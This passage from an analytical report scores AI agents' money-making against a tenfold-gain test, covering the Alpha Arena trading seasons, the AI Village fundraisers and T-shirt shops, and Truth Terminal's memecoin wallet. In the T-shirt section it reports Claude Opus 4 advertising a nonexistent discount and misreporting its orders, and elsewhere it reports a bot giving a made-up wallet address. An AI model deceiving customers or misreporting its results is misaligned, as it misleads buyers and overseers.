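| Model | Balance (ForkLog) | Balance implied by Protos | Share of the required gain |
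|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 | −4.7% to −3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 | −6.3% to −5.1% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 | −6.4% to −5.0% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 | −7.0% to −6.5% |
| All six | $42,298 | $43,171 | −3.3% to −3.1% |

ForkLog adds that the contest's own website showed even worse results. The Protos figures are worse for Gemini and GPT-5 but not for Claude and Grok, and their total is slightly higher. The most likely explanation is timing. Qwen and DeepSeek may have closed their positions before either list came out, so their balances no longer changed, while the other four still held contracts whose value changed by the minute. The difference hardly affects the scores, because both lists show the same winner and a combined loss of 28% to 30%.

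Qwen's 2.5% score doesn't include the cost of running the model. One call every two to three minutes for 17 days is about 8,200 to 12,200 calls. At an assumed 2 cents each, they would cost $160 to $240 and lower the score to between 2.2% and 2.3%. Qwen started with only $10,000, so its $2,231 gain is 0.25% of the full $900,000.

Trading fees do not explain the losses. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees on 238 trades but lost $5,671, so it would have lost over $4,300 even without fees. Qwen made only 43 trades by Sina's count, but its positions were so large that it paid the most in fees, $1,654. Without fees, its score would have been 4.3%.

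The closing date mattered much more. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek's profit peaked above $13,000, which implies an account of at least $23,000 and at least 14% of the required gain. By 3 November the account had lost more than half its peak value.

### Season 1.5: Grok's four accounts

For the next round, season 1.5, Nof1 switched to tokens that track the prices of the Nasdaq index and technology shares such as Nvidia and Tesla. Eight models traded them from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Each model ran four $10,000 accounts, for a total stake of $320,000 across all eight. The model had no extra conditions in one account, had to trade defensively in another, could see its rivals' balances in a third, and could use the maximum leverage in the fourth.

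Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the group lost about a third of its capital. That is a raw multiple of about 0.67, or −3.7% of the gain needed to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

The winner was Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Sina gives its return as 12.11% across the four accounts, a profit of $4,844, and 34.59% in the best one, where Grok could see its rivals. These returns are 1.3% and 3.8% of the gain the test requires. Musk joked in response that he saw a way to pay for his company's computer chips, according to Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*.

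Other reports give different figures for the best account, probably because of their dates. The AI news website Aigazine puts it at $16,171, which would be 6.9% of the required gain. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that analysed the trades, notes that the accounts kept trading after the official close, until 12 December. The 3 December figure is the right one to score because Nof1 had set that date as the end.

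Grok's result looks more consistent than a single lucky account. According to Aigazine, its other three accounts gained 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%. If so, Grok had four of the six profitable accounts. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 accounts, four per model, the chance that some model would profit in all four of its accounts would be about 1 in 300.

But the four accounts were not independent trials, because the same model traded the same shares in the same two weeks. If it leaned the right way in one account, it probably did in the others. Grok's consistency shows that it had a steady trading style, which happened to suit those two weeks. About 85% of its profit also came from one account.

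Grok also fails the announcement condition, because Nof1 had listed it as a "mystery model". There is no sign, though, that xAI entered several unnamed versions and claimed only the best.

According to Aigazine, the winners of season 1, Qwen and DeepSeek, later lost about 40% each, with balances of $5,953 and $5,940 after the close. Qwen had made few trades in October, but it made 1,418 in the account where it could see its rivals, compared with Grok's 158.

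Nof1 has not yet run another season. It raised $15 million in May 2026, and in late November Sina reported that season 2 was still in preparation. Nof1 plans to test its own models, let them search the web and reason for longer, and add comparison accounts that follow simple rules such as buying and holding. Commenting on season 1.5, Azhang told Business Standard that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need an elaborate harness and data platform to have a chance.

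### Other contests

Alpha Arena's results are typical. The finance blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests in which AI models trade or make market predictions. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two, according to Business Standard. Judging each contest by its best model would therefore make AI trading look profitable every time.

Some contests include people. Digital Quant 2026, which began on 30 March and was due to last more than 60 days, had 27 teams trading shares, commodities and crypto with about $6.1 million in total. According to MPost's *'Human vs. OpenClaw Chaos Mode' Debuts At Digital Quant 2026*, human teams designed algorithms, while AI agents built on OpenClaw, an agent framework, devised and carried out their own strategies towards goals that participants had set.

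After a week, the leading team was up 22.69%, or about $36,700, according to MPost's *Digital Quant 2026 Launches Groundbreaking AI-Powered Cross-Asset Trading Championship* (2026). That return is 2.5% of the required 900% gain, the same as Qwen's score. MPost describes the human teams as ahead at that stage, so the leader was presumably not an agent, though three AI teams were in the top nine. A one-week ranking is weak evidence of the final result. In Alpha Arena, two models had doubled their money after nine days, but a week later one was up 22% and the other 5%.

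The only use of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, in Alpha Arena was by spectators betting on the models. Ross (2025) recalls in *Zero alpha* that Polymarket offered a bet on whether any model would reach $50,000, five times its starting stake. He thought this was optimistic, and no model came close.

People in the industry give two reasons for thinking that these contests understate what AI can do. One is that the organisers handicap the models. Azhang said that language models handle series of numbers badly and that Nof1 deliberately gave them nothing else. The other comes from Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle and expects the same agents to perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. That is plausible, but part of the profit would then come from the fund's data and systems, and under the strict rules a second operator would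 have to pay for those too.

Secrecy may also keep the best traders out of public contests. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. But he added that once such strategies work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on them pays better than publicity. The contest losses are therefore weaker evidence about AI in general, but a secret success would still not pass the test, because a pass has to be public from the start.

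Live contests are still a better test than replaying old markets. If a model's training text describes the March 2020 crash, its simulated profits from that month don't show that it can trade.

Trading is also easier to scale up than a shop. The prompt Nof1 published shows about $2.7 billion of open bitcoin contracts on Hyperliquid. Even with 20 times leverage, a $100,000 account could hold only $2 million of them, so a strategy that worked on bitcoin with $10,000 might well work with $100,000.

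### Why eleven more such fortnights would not make tenfold

Qwen scored 2.5%, but its account was ahead of the pace needed to grow tenfold in 12 months. At a steady growth rate, a $10,000 account on that pace would hold $11,130 after 17 days, and one on pace to grow tenfold in six months would hold $12,390. Qwen had $12,231. Twelve consecutive seasons with the same return would multiply its starting money by 11.2 (1.223^12) in less than seven months.

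This projection assumes that Qwen's best result is its normal one, although its account looks like the luckiest of the six. The average account kept 70.5% of its money, and repeating that result for 12 seasons would turn $100,000 into about $1,500. Neither projection is a sensible forecast.

Qwen would also fail the test if it had 11 seasons like its first and one in which it lost 40%, because it would finish with about 5.5 times its stake instead of the required ten. Its actual record is one season of each kind. If it had carried its October balance into season 1.5 and lost the same share as it actually did, its original $10,000 would have become about $7,300.

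Nof1 would not defend the projection either, since its design post says that rankings changed between trial runs and that early successes might be luck.

### How often luck alone makes tenfold

There is a limit to how often a trader with no skill can pass the test. Suppose the trader starts with $100,000, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching $1 million. Suppose also that every bet is fair, so that on average it leaves the trader with the same amount of money.

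Since no bet changes the average, the average final balance over all the ways the betting could go is at most $100,000. Let *p* be the chance of reaching $1 million. The successful runs contribute *p* × $1,000,000 to that average, and the others contribute at least zero because there is no debt. Therefore:

*p* × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, so *p* ≤ 1/10

The bound holds for any number of bets of any size. For any multiple *m*, not only ten, the chance of ever reaching *m* times the stake is at most 1 in *m*. The mathematician Jean Ville proved a general version in 1939.

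A reckless bettor can reach the limit exactly, either with one bet that pays ten times the stake or with a series of coin flips. On each flip, the bettor stakes the whole balance or the amount still needed to reach $1 million, whichever is smaller. Every run ends at $1 million or at zero, so each has exactly a one in ten chance of success. A successful run can look like a trader who made several good decisions in a row.

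Real markets shift the limit a little. Fees lower it by making the average bet slightly worse than fair. Rising markets raise it, because even randomly chosen investments then make money on average. If the best no-skill strategy grows money by 20% on average over the period, the limit becomes 12%. The ban on debt is realistic, since an exchange like Hyperliquid closes losing positions before the account goes far below zero.

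Under the same rule, a trader in a fair game has up to an 82% chance of being 22% ahead at some point and up to a 50% chance of doubling its money, so the contest winners proved little. To estimate the actual chance in season 1, Ross simulated random trades in the same coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. About 10% of the simulated runs did as well as the best model did at the 27 October peak. By the end of the season, he found, none of the six models was doing better than random.

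Ross's simulation cannot rule out a small amount of skill, because 17 days of such volatile trading would hide it. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims the models have skill.

### Picking the winner from many entrants

The limit of 1 in 10 applies to one bettor. With *n* independent bettors who each have that chance, the chance that at least one of them makes tenfold is:

1 − 0.9^*n*

If each bettor independently has a 10% chance of a tenfold gain, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47% with six bettors, the number of models in season 1, and 97% with 32, the number of accounts in season 1.5. An organiser who ran a contest with 32 reckless entrants would therefore very likely be able to announce that an AI had passed the tenfold test.

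If one random trader has a 10% chance of matching the best model at the peak, as Ross estimates, the formula gives a 47% chance that at least one of six will. The formula assumes the traders are independent, but real entrants tend to win and lose together because they trade the same assets at the same time.

The models in Alpha Arena did not bet this recklessly. If all 38 accounts had done so independently, the chance that none would grow tenfold would have been under 2%. Exit plans and leverage limits kept most of them from staking everything on one outcome.

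An operator can guarantee that one of its agents turns $100,000 into $1 million by having ten agents each bet $100,000, at fair odds, on a different one of ten equally likely outcomes. The operator spends $1 million and gets $1 million back, but it can advertise the winning agent's tenfold return.

The strict rules prevent this by dividing an operator's total result by its total stake, which here gives a multiple of 1. The ten accounts are then scored like one bettor with $1 million, so the chance that their total grows tenfold by luck is again at most 1 in 10. This limit holds for any number of accounts.

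This does not account for separate operators. If the entrants in each of the 11 contests that Flat Circle tracked had bet everything as a group, independently of the other contests, there would have been a 69% chance that at least one group passed. A single pass in trading is therefore interesting but not convincing, even when it meets every strict rule.

### What would separate skill from luck

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test. An agent that starts each run with $100,000 would pass twice in a row by luck at most 1 time in 100, and three times in a row at most 1 time in 1,000. The runs have to follow one another, because accounts that trade at the same time can win on the same bet. The operator also has to fix the number of runs beforehand. Two passes in three attempts are weaker evidence than two in two, because luck can produce at least two passes in three attempts 2.8% of the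 time.

Smaller gains take much longer to confirm. The six results in season 1 differed from their average by about 35 percentage points, in the usual statistical measure of spread. The uncertainty in an agent's average return shrinks with the square root of the number of seasons, and a common standard is that the average should be at least twice the uncertainty. The number of seasons needed is therefore:

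seasons = (2 × 35 ÷ average gain per season, in %)²

A contest would need about ten seasons, or less than six months, to detect the skill of an agent that truly averaged 22% a season. For an agent that averaged 5%, it would need 196 seasons, or about nine years. No contest will run for nine years, so short contests can detect only the enormous skill that the tenfold test requires, and they have not detected it so far.

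Even a single run can be informative if its drawdowns are recorded. A drawdown is a fall from an account's highest balance so far, and DeepSeek's was at least 54%. When a trader with no skill makes many small, fair bets, the account either climbs another 1% after each new high or first falls by some larger share *d* of that high. The chance of climbing first is *d* ÷ (*d* + 0.01). To grow tenfold without ever falling by *d*, the account has to climb first about 231 times in a row.

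| Largest drawdown during the run | Chance of making tenfold by luck |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 in 80,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 100 |
| 100% | about 1 in 10 |

An agent that made tenfold without ever losing a fifth of its money would therefore be very hard to explain by luck.

This argument fails if one trade supplies most of the gain. A bettor who risks only 20% of the account on a single long shot that would bring in $900,000 has a 2.2% chance of passing, and a winner's record would show no drawdown. The operator therefore has to publish every trade, not just a chart of the balance. Alpha Arena does this well, since outsiders can check the season 1 trades on Hyperliquid and Nof1 released the models' prompts and reasoning for season 1.5.

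The last check is to compare the agent with someone who held the same assets. Sina notes that season 1 had no buy-and-hold benchmark for bitcoin. The benchmark also has to match the agent's leverage and direction. Claude almost never went short, according to Nof1, so it would tend to do well whenever prices rose. If bitcoin rises 10%, an account that holds five times its value in bitcoin contracts gains about 50% before costs without any further decisions, so only a larger gain could be evidence of good trading.

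The same problem arises without leverage. An agent that held one asset throughout, as crypto agents often do with their tokens, earned the same return as the benchmark, so the only decision to credit it with is choosing that asset.

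## Scoring the AI Village's charity fundraising

In the AI Village, several language models work towards a shared goal while anyone can watch online. Its agents have held two charity fundraisers, which raised $1,984 in spring 2025 but only $510 in April 2026, although the 2026 models were far more capable. Neither fundraiser can be scored as a multiple of its starting stake, because the agents had none and the money came as gifts. This section instead uses two other measures of how far the agents were from $1 million.

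AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI and runs the village. The idea for the village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who wanted to give 100 agents a computer each and stream what they did.

### Four agents and a chat room full of people

The first run started with two Claude models, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet, and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. AI Digest replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models during the run. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the village ran for 30 days, about two hours a day. The agents saw screenshots of their computers and clicked and typed as a person would. They shared a group chat that any viewer could join.

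The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives children vitamin A supplements, and later added Malaria Consortium for European supporters who could not donate to the first charity. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium, against a target of $7,000. Four agents worked two hours a day for 30 days, a total of 240 agent-hours, so they raised about $8.27 per agent-hour. The agents' appeal on the last day, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 26 supporters across the two pages, which makes the average gift $76.

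Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, sent out a press release and ran a Twitter account, where its best-received posts were about mosquito executives panicking over malaria donations. Of the other agents, o1 was suspended from Reddit for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons nobody could work out. According to AI Digest, several agents typed email subjects into the recipient field and wrote dozens of planning documents that their teammates could not open.

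Viewers helped and hindered the agents. One told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it had made up the donor's email address it was trying to write to. Others got agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos or write maths exercises in Spanish. Viewers were not running the experiment, so their advice does not break the strict rule against interventions, but the staff broke it by urging the agents to stop writing reports and by telling GPT-4.1, which had replaced GPT-4o, to go to sleep because it was getting in the others' way.

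### More capable models, a quarter of the money

On the village's first anniversary, AI Digest set the same goal again. This time Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to raise money for Doctors Without Borders, and two more models joined in the last days. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports a final total of $510 from 17 donors, about a tenth of the agents' $5,000 target.

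The income per hour is less certain. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, writes that AI Digest aimed for a similar number of hours to the year before. If that came to 240 agent-hours, the team raised about $2.13 per agent-hour. AI Digest's timeline appears to list 93 hours, which gives $5.48 if that is the combined total and $1.37 if each of the four agents ran that long. All three figures are below the 2025 figure of $8.27.

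The 2026 agents clearly produced more than the 2025 agents. They built a 29-page campaign site, a trivia quiz, a memory game and a promotional video, and they often fixed mistakes within minutes of hearing about them. But for the first twelve days they had the wrong target. They believed the 2025 agents had raised $232, a figure from one agent's page, and announced on 10 April that they had beaten that total. Four days later a staff member told them the real total was about $2,000.

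### Ability, audience and novelty

Tekofsky's explanation is that people were less excited to follow along, and viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. AI Digest had closed the chat to humans, so viewers could no longer prod the agents. Agents were also no longer a novelty, because many people now used them at work.

The donors' messages support the part about novelty. *AI Village Turns 1*, the fundraising page set up by claude.opus.46.model (2026), shows six donors. Five left a comment, and all five congratulated or thanked the agents. One wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." Only two also praised the charity. People often sponsor a charity run for the runner's sake too, but a runner's friends stay interested even though running is common.

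The two runs had similar early totals, which is hard to explain if the public had simply lost interest in AI fundraisers. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* reports that the 2025 agents collected $257 within a week. In *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) announced that the 2026 agents had $235 from six supporters after nine days. Most of the gap opened later, when the 2025 agents raised about $56 a day and the 2026 agents about $20.

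The audience probably grew during the 2025 run. AI Digest's Twitter following rose from about 800 to 3,800 in the two and a half months to early June 2025, according to Manifund's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, and TechCrunch covered the village. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attracted hundreds of followers of its own, while GPT-5.4 had barely ten in 2026. Attracting followers is part of a fundraiser's job, so some of the difference in audience reflects performance.

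Smaller gifts account for about half of the fall. The average gift was $30 in 2026, against $76 the year before. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given $76 each, the total would have been about $1,300. Two gifts of about $630 each could account for the higher average in 2025. Joel Becker, who recommended grants to the project, complained on Manifund that the effective sample size was tiny.

AI Digest had also introduced a rule that Tekofsky's explanation leaves out. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that agents now need staff approval before contacting people or posting on websites meant for humans, and that the message has to offer the recipient substantial value. Appeals for money rarely meet that requirement. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), the agent gemini-3-1-pro describes waiting for staff to review several requests. Halfway through the campaign,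 AI Digest introduced a tool for these requests, and a bug lost that day's batch.

The rule did not cover messages to other AIs, and most of the promotion was aimed at them. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents. This had some effect, since one donation came from a man and his Claude agent, but agents have very little money. Tekofsky attributes the choice to habit, since the village's agents had spent the previous week talking to outside agents. They also had good reason to post where they needed no permission.

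The agents were partly to blame for the poor result. They did not check the $232 figure, and they were slow to see that posting to other agents brought in little money. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Gemini posted appeals on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in effective charity, someone replied that promotional comments might count as spam. The 2026 models were much better at making things, but it is unclear whether they were any better at finding donors. Andon Market's agent had a similar weakness, since it could stock and decorate a shop but could not fill it with customers.

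The two totals are therefore weak evidence about ability. A fairer comparison would run old and new models in the same month, with the same rules and separate donation pages, and repeat the contest several times. AI Digest has not tried this, and Tekofsky describes the village as a field experiment that does not allow straightforward conclusions.

### Why donations do not produce a multiple

The fundraisers have no raw multiple, because their stake and closing value were both zero. AI Digest gave the agents no money to invest, and each donation went from the donor to the charity through a donation website. The agents never held the donations, whereas the agents in "Scoring crypto agents that hold token wealth" did hold the tokens they were given.

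Giving the agents a stake would not improve their score. If AI Digest had put $100,000 in their account in 2025, and they had left it untouched and been allowed to keep the donations, the account would have closed at $101,984. The earned multiple is calculated after subtracting the $1,984 in donations and the computing bill of roughly $4,600, so it would be 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if the agents had raised $1 million at the same cost.

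The strict rules deduct gifts because otherwise anyone who wanted an AI to pass could send it $900,000. The result still looks harsh, since persuading strangers to give money is a skill that charities pay for. If a charity hired the agent to raise money, the agent's fee would count as income. At a hypothetical fee of 10%, the 2025 team would have earned $198.

### Dollars raised per dollar spent

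The closest substitute for a multiple is the amount raised divided by what the campaign cost. In 2025, computing and infrastructure cost the village about $3,700 a month, or roughly $4,600 for the campaign's 38 calendar days.

Staff time is harder to price. Sage's 2025 budget was $0.8 million a year for the equivalent of 2.75 full-time employees, including $60,000 for models and marketing. The rest, which covers contractors and administration as well as staff, comes to about $269,000 per employee a year, or $28,000 for 38 days. The strict rules exclude time spent building the harness or studying the logs, so charging a whole employee to the campaign would be too much. The middle row for 2025 is instead based on one hour of help for each day the village ran, at $50 an hour.

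| Run | Costs counted | Total cost | Raised per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Computing | $4,600 | 43 cents |
| 2025 | Computing and an hour of staff help a day | $6,100 | 32 cents |
| 2025 | Computing and one full-time employee | $32,600 | 6 cents |
| 2026 | Four agents' equal share of the computing | $2,000 | 25 cents |
| 2026 | The whole village's computing | $7,600 | 7 cents |

The 2026 rows show a range because AI Digest was by then spending about $10,000 a month on more than 15 agents, most of which were not fundraising. The four fundraisers ran on their developers' best models, which probably cost more than an equal share of that spending, so the true figure is somewhere between an equal share and the full amount.

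Every row is below a dollar, so the charities would have received more if AI Digest had sent them its computing budget. AI Digest ran the campaign to see what the agents could do, not to raise money efficiently. The figures are still relevant to the tenfold test, which measures whether an agent brings in more than it costs to run.

The ratio also doesn't account for scale. An agent that spent 10 cents on one email and received $10 would score 100, while a campaign that spent $100,000 to raise $1 million would score 10. The ratio improves whenever model prices fall, even if the agent gets no better at persuading people. It also counts every gift as the agent's achievement, although some donors would have given the same money to charity anyway.

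### Progress towards $900,000

The other substitute compares the total with the $900,000 gain needed for a full pass. The 2025 run raised 0.22% of that amount and the 2026 run raised 0.06%. At the first run's pace, counting its 30 days as a month, the agents would need about 454 months, or 38 years, to raise $900,000. If the weekends when the village was closed are also counted, they would need 47 years.

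Running the agents around the clock would cut the 38 years to about three, if donations rose in proportion to the hours worked. Kokotajlo estimated in mid-2025 that running four agents continuously would cost $400,000 a year, or about $11.40 per agent-hour. The agents raised only $8.27 per agent-hour, so the campaign would spend over $1.2 million to collect $900,000. Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* argued for more funding on scientific grounds and did not suggest that the agents would pay for themselves.

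Donations would probably not grow in proportion to the hours anyway. Raising $900,000 would take about 11,800 gifts at $76 each, or 30,000 at the 2026 average. The first campaign had 26 donors, many of whom presumably already followed the village. More hours do not create more followers, and the second campaign suggests that followers become less generous.

A straight-line projection would be too pessimistic for a shop that reinvested its profits, but a fundraiser gives away everything it collects. Its growth has to come from a larger audience or a better reputation, and the total raised doesn't measure either. A single rich donor could also make the fundraiser reach the target much sooner than the projected 38 years.

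Neither substitute measures how much good the money did. The agents' donation pages list $3,500 as the estimated cost of saving one life through either charity, so the 2025 total would pay for a little over half of that. Suleyman's test doesn't account for this because it measures progress in dollars.

### The T-shirt contest

A later village contest was much closer to what Suleyman described in 2023. From 26 June to 15 July 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from their own online shops. Each used Printful, which prints a T-shirt or sticker after a customer orders it and ships it to them, so the agents needed no stock. They had no advertising budget. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the final figures, which a staff member took from the Printful accounts.

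| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 34% |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 21% |
| All four | 44 | $979 | $255 | 26% |

The profit is 0.03% of $900,000. Three weeks of computing at the 2025 rate would have cost about $2,400, so the shops together lost roughly $2,200 after computing costs. They made about 10 cents of profit, before those costs, for each dollar of computing. A multiple of starting money can't be calculated because the agents again started with nothing.

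The agents' own reports would have produced a different ranking. Claude Opus 4 misread the Printful page and reported 40 orders, while o3 reported zero. Any score for an agent's business should therefore come from the payment records.

Some of the winner's sales may also have come from a false claim. Claude Opus 4 advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. Its rival o3 went through the checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so. Claude then presented the article as part of the mystery. Advertising a discount that does not exist is illegal in many countries. Under the condition on lawful conduct, a scorer would have to deduct the profit from any sales the false discount caused, up to the full $126.

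The shops had a fair amount of human help. Viewers solved the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and also flooded the chat with invented market news, until AI Digest closed it partway through. Gemini switched to a bear design after reading that bear merchandise was in demand. Staff lent their details for identity checks, which the strict rules allow because the law or the website required a human. Gemini 2.5 Pro recounts in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that staff later restarted its computer and showed it that it had been clicking in the wrong places. This counts as an intervention because it repaired the agent's mistakes.

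The customers seem to have been mostly the same people as the donors. Claude's first sale was a set of AI Village stickers, and one viewer bought a shirt they could not wear because the agent offered only extra-small. The village still ran for about two hours each weekday, so each of the four agents worked roughly 30 hours. Customers spent about $8 per agent-hour, almost exactly what donors had given in the spring, but the agents kept only about $2 of that after Printful's charges.

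## Scoring crypto agents that hold token wealth

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X, is the only agent in the four groups whose holdings ever exceeded ten times its starting money. In late 2024 its wallet held crypto tokens with a quoted value of about $40 million, 800 times the $50,000 it had received from an investor that summer. But strangers had given it nearly all of the tokens, and the bot's creator controlled the wallet. Without the gifts, its holdings were between 0 and 1.8 times its starting money.

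### From a $50,000 grant to $40 million on paper

Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal in 2024 by training a language model on his conversations with Claude. He told Pirate Wires, a US media company, that a coding mistake had filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude refused his requests, so the model became a crude, attention-seeking version of him. The bot kept posting about the "Goatse Gospels", a joke religion that two Claude models had made up while talking to each other, based on an obscene picture from the early internet.

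The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the bot in July 2024 and offered it a grant. According to the Daily Dot, the bot asked for money for a better processor, further training and "financial security", plus a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth $50,000. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that the bot first gave him a made-up bitcoin address, much as Claudius made up a Venmo account, and that Ayrey had to create a real wallet to receive the money.

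On 10 October a stranger created a memecoin, a crypto token based on a joke with no business behind it, and named it Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) after one of the bot's posts. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, describe the token's developer as anonymous, and Andreessen has denied owning any GOAT. On 12 October the bot shared a wallet address, and people began sending it tokens. The blockchain analysis company Arkham, in *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), counted 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet by 15 October, worth about $635,000.

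The bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey, according to The Information, and within ten days the token's market value passed $500 million. A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, about a billion for GOAT.

Most of the bot's wealth came from a different token, Fartcoin, which traders created from another of its ideas. Squiffs explains in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar* that early buyers sent the bot part of the supply as a tribute, making it the largest holder. Fartcoin's market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. GOAT's market value peaked at $1.3 billion, so the 1.93 million GOAT tokens were never worth more than about $2.5 million.

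The table gives the tokens' quoted value on different dates, leaving out whatever remained of the bitcoin.

| Date | Source | Quoted value | Multiple of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Arkham | $656,000 | 13 |
| 24 October 2024 | CryptoRank | $3.9 million | 78 |
| 24 October 2024 | Unchained | $9.4 million | 188 |
| Late 2024 | CoinGape | over $40 million | over 800 |

CoinGape, a crypto news site, credits its $40 million figure to Arkham's data. It calls the $40,000 of Fartcoin that grew to $25 million an "investment", although the bot had not bought any. The $40 million is second-hand but plausible, because in January the wallet held about 20 million Fartcoins, which would have been worth $48 million at that month's peak of roughly $2.40 each. MDZ puts the bot's winnings at $66 million, which would require another $18 million from its other tokens.

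### The private sale

An anonymous buyer bought 15 million Fartcoins from the wallet in a private sale on 21 January 2025 and was expected to hold them long term. Amaral (2025) reports in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* that the token's price fell 13% in a day after the sale became public.

The $25 million is probably a paper value too. CryptoRank gives a price of $1.45 on 23 January, after a 13% fall. The price before the fall would have been about $1.67, which values 15 million tokens at $25 million. A buyer who promises not to resell normally pays less than the market price, so the wallet probably received less than $25 million.

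The sale left 5.1 million Fartcoins in the wallet, then worth $7.4 million. CryptoRank prints "5.1B", but its price and total imply millions. CoinGape reports that the bot's side used the proceeds to buy more GOAT, but it is unclear how much. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia and a weak source, puts the bot's GOAT at 0.5% of the supply, or about 5 million tokens. The original 1.93 million and the 3.07 million that an unidentified trader bought with $1.2 million of Fartcoin around that time add up to exactly 5 million. If that trader was acting for the bot, as many people suspected, the purchase used only a small part of $25 million, and the rest may have gone to the foundation that Ayrey set up that month.

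The holdings' current value depends on token prices, which can halve in a week. If nobody has moved the 5.1 million Fartcoins, they are worth $51,000 for each cent of the token's price, so they exceed $1 million only when the price is above about 20 cents. The 5 million GOAT would add $50,000 for each cent of GOAT's price. These values assume that somebody would buy the whole holding at the latest price.

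### Who controlled the wallet, the posts and the sales

Anyone can see what a crypto wallet holds, but only someone with its private key, a kind of password, can spend it. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that Ayrey said on X in October 2024 that he controlled Truth Terminal's wallet. The bot could not sign transactions, so it could not trade. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* concluded that nobody would know "whether this dog can truly hunt" until it could.

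After the bot complained that it had no wallet of its own, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help set one up. The bot replied by asking what species Russell was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and a token called RUSSELL rose in price, Unchained reports. Armstrong repeated his offer.

Responsibility for the posts is more divided. Ayrey said that the bot wrote all of them and that he did not slip messages into its prompts. But he also told Pirate Wires that he didn't let it post some things, and he eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto users. One user had got the bot to post about a token by threatening to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Blocking such a post is sensible, but under the strict rules it is a business decision, because posts were the bot's only product.

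Humans alone decided to sell Truth Terminal's FARTCOIN. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, Ayrey discussed the holdings with a financial committee, which wanted to avoid upsetting the market, and they accepted an anonymous offer. CryptoRank reports that Ayrey had become legally responsible for the wallet, and the new foundation took over managing it. Pirate Wires describes the foundation as a way for the bot to enter into contracts through human custodians.

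Truth Terminal might well have ended up poorer if it had held its own wallet key. Pirate Wires reports that the bot repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. It therefore breaks the condition on interventions more thoroughly than the office shops did, since Claudius at least chose what to buy and set the prices.

### Why nobody could have sold at the quoted price

A quoted price comes from the latest trade, which may have involved a few hundred dollars. If a billion tokens exist, one small purchase that raises the price by a cent adds $10 million to the market value, although almost no new money has come in. The same happens in reverse. On 20 October 2024 the bot misspelled "groups", and traders who took this as proof of a human author sold their GOAT. The price fell by nearly 60%, erasing more than $150 million of market value, although the wallet had not sold any tokens.

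When someone sells tokens to a pool of the kind described in "How to score a result", a short formula gives the share of the paper value that they receive, ignoring fees:

share received = tokens in the pool ÷ (tokens in the pool + tokens sold)

The wallet's SCOOP tokens show how little of a token holding's paper value a sale can bring in. SCOOP was a memecoin whose creators gave the bot half of all the tokens. Blockworks valued that half at over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. If every other SCOOP token had been in the pool, selling the bot's half would have brought in 50% of its paper value. If the pool had held a tenth of all the tokens, the sale would have brought in 17%, or about $730,000 at the later valuation.

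Many other tokens had no real value. The wallet soon held more than 300 kinds, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the famous address to get it noticed. The wallet's total value also depended on the hour it was measured. The table's two figures for 24 October differ by $5.5 million, more than a hundred times the original grant.

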